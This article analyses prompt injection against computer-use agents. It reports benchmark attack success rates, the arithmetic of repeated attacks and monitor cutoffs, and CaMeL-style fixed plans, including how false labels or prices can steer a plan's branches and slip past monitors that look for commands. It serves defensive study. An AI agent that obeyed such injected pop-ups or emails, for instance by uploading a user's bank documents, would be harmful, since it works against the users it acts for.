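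The browser test used 110 scenarios with 10 attempts each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 (2.64%) succeeded, spread over 10 scenarios. With auto mode on, none succeeded.

Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. The browser results also omit how often auto mode blocks harmless actions, which users would need to know to judge how much it disrupts their work.

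One safeguard seems to have made injection easier. When a classifier detects possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology, the system switches from Fable 5.1 to an older Claude model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts without injection safeguards. The attack succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successes, and in less than 1% of the others. Some scenarios may have been both more likely to trigger the switch and easier to attack, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

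### Injection rates of recent models

Gray Swan also has a fixed benchmark of attacks from its public competitions, which allows a rough comparison between companies. The 2026 version covers coding, tool use and computer use, and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. All three companies have since released newer models.

| Model | Injection safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
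|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Whatever the public version includes | 9.2% |

Gray Swan ran all three tests. Anthropic published the results for Claude and Gemini, based on 1,804 attacks, and OpenAI published its own, based on 1,810. The two sets of attacks are probably almost the same, so Claude's lead is likely real, particularly since Claude's injection safeguards were off. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%.

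The overall figure hides a weakness on screens. Fable 5.1's rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

Even for one model, the result depends heavily on the version of the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% at release. In the later system card, its rate is 4.8%. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started including cases in which an older model takes over.

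OpenAI's internal results look much better than Gray Swan's. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack success rate of 0.21% per attempt would give about 3% over 15 independent attempts, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra against the same kind of automated attacker, which may have prepared it better for the internal test.

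Little is public about injections against GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the newer model's system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. That is weak evidence about injections, which need separate tests.

### Why a 1% success rate is still dangerous

At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

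Anthropic's results show how much it matters that real attempts aren't independent. Against Claude Opus 5 with thinking switched off, 3.57% of computer-use attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded in only four of the 14 scenarios, but would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them if the 200 attempts per scenario had been independent.

In the four weak scenarios, though, the average success rate was about 12.5% per attempt, which gives an attacker who makes 10 independent attempts a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. An overall average can therefore make a system look moderately safe everywhere when it is very safe on some tasks and easy to attack on others.

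Results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 show the effect of repeated attempts more directly. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on its computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios then too, the last two rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios.

An attacker can also try an attack once on each of many people. If an email hijacks 1% of the agents that read it, sending it to 1,000 people who use such agents will hijack 10 agents on average. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, for example because the email fails against everyone who uses one model and often succeeds against those who use another.

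A monitor can help by cutting off an attacker who keeps failing. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the monitor detects one failed attempt in five and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2),

or about 5%. Without the monitor, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. This works only if the service can recognise the same attacker again, which is difficult when anyone can open a new account or test attacks on their own copy of the agent.

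### Plans fixed before the agent looks at the screen

The design behind CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before any untrusted data can influence it. A screen agent normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one, so this design seems a poor fit. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to computer-use agents by putting branches in the plan.

For the glasses, a planner that has received only the user's request might write the following plan.

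1. Open the shop and search for glasses.
2. If a cookie notice appears, reject the cookies.
3. Sort by price and open the first result.
4. If it is in stock and costs less than $50, put it in the basket. If it is out of stock, open the next result.
5. If it costs $50 or more, stop and ask the user.

Another model then looks at the screen, but only to answer questions in the plan, such as whether there is a cookie notice or where the sort menu is. It can't add steps. If a pop-up contains instructions to upload the user's bank documents, as in *VPI-Bench*, the agent won't upload them even if the pop-up fully deceives the model that reads it, because no branch of the plan includes an upload.

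The attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. A seller who can put text or an image near the first result might add a false "out of stock" label, and the agent would open the next result, which could be the seller's own. The agent follows the plan at every step, but the user pays more than necessary. A false price could also make the agent exceed the $50 limit. These attacks need a false fact rather than an instruction, so a monitor that looks for commands might not detect them.

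A person can't easily rule this out by reviewing the plan. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 paths, and a path that looks reasonable at each step can end badly. It is easier to restrict what any path can do. If no branch contains a payment, a false label can at worst put the wrong glasses in the basket. If the task requires payment, the software can show the user the item and total from the checkout page, but it also needs to get those values from a source the attacker doesn't control.

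Even an agent that follows a fixed plan needs checks on its click targets, because a model that looks at the screen still has to supply the coordinates and could choose the wrong button.

This protection makes the agent less flexible, because the planner has to anticipate cookie notices, login pages, sold-out items and whatever else might appear on a site it hasn't looked at. If it had a suitable branch 95% of the time at each step, the agent would get through a 20-step task without an unexpected screen only about 36% of the time. The real figure should be much higher for a familiar form than for an unfamiliar website.

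When something unexpected appears, it is safer for the agent to stop and ask the user, or to let the planner choose from a short list of standard problems such as "login required", than to show the planner the screen and ask for a new plan, because any attacker's text on the screen would reach the planner too. Chrome's critic, which Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL, allows more flexibility but carries more risk, because Gemini's planner continues to read pages and choose new actions, and the critic has to recognise the bad ones.
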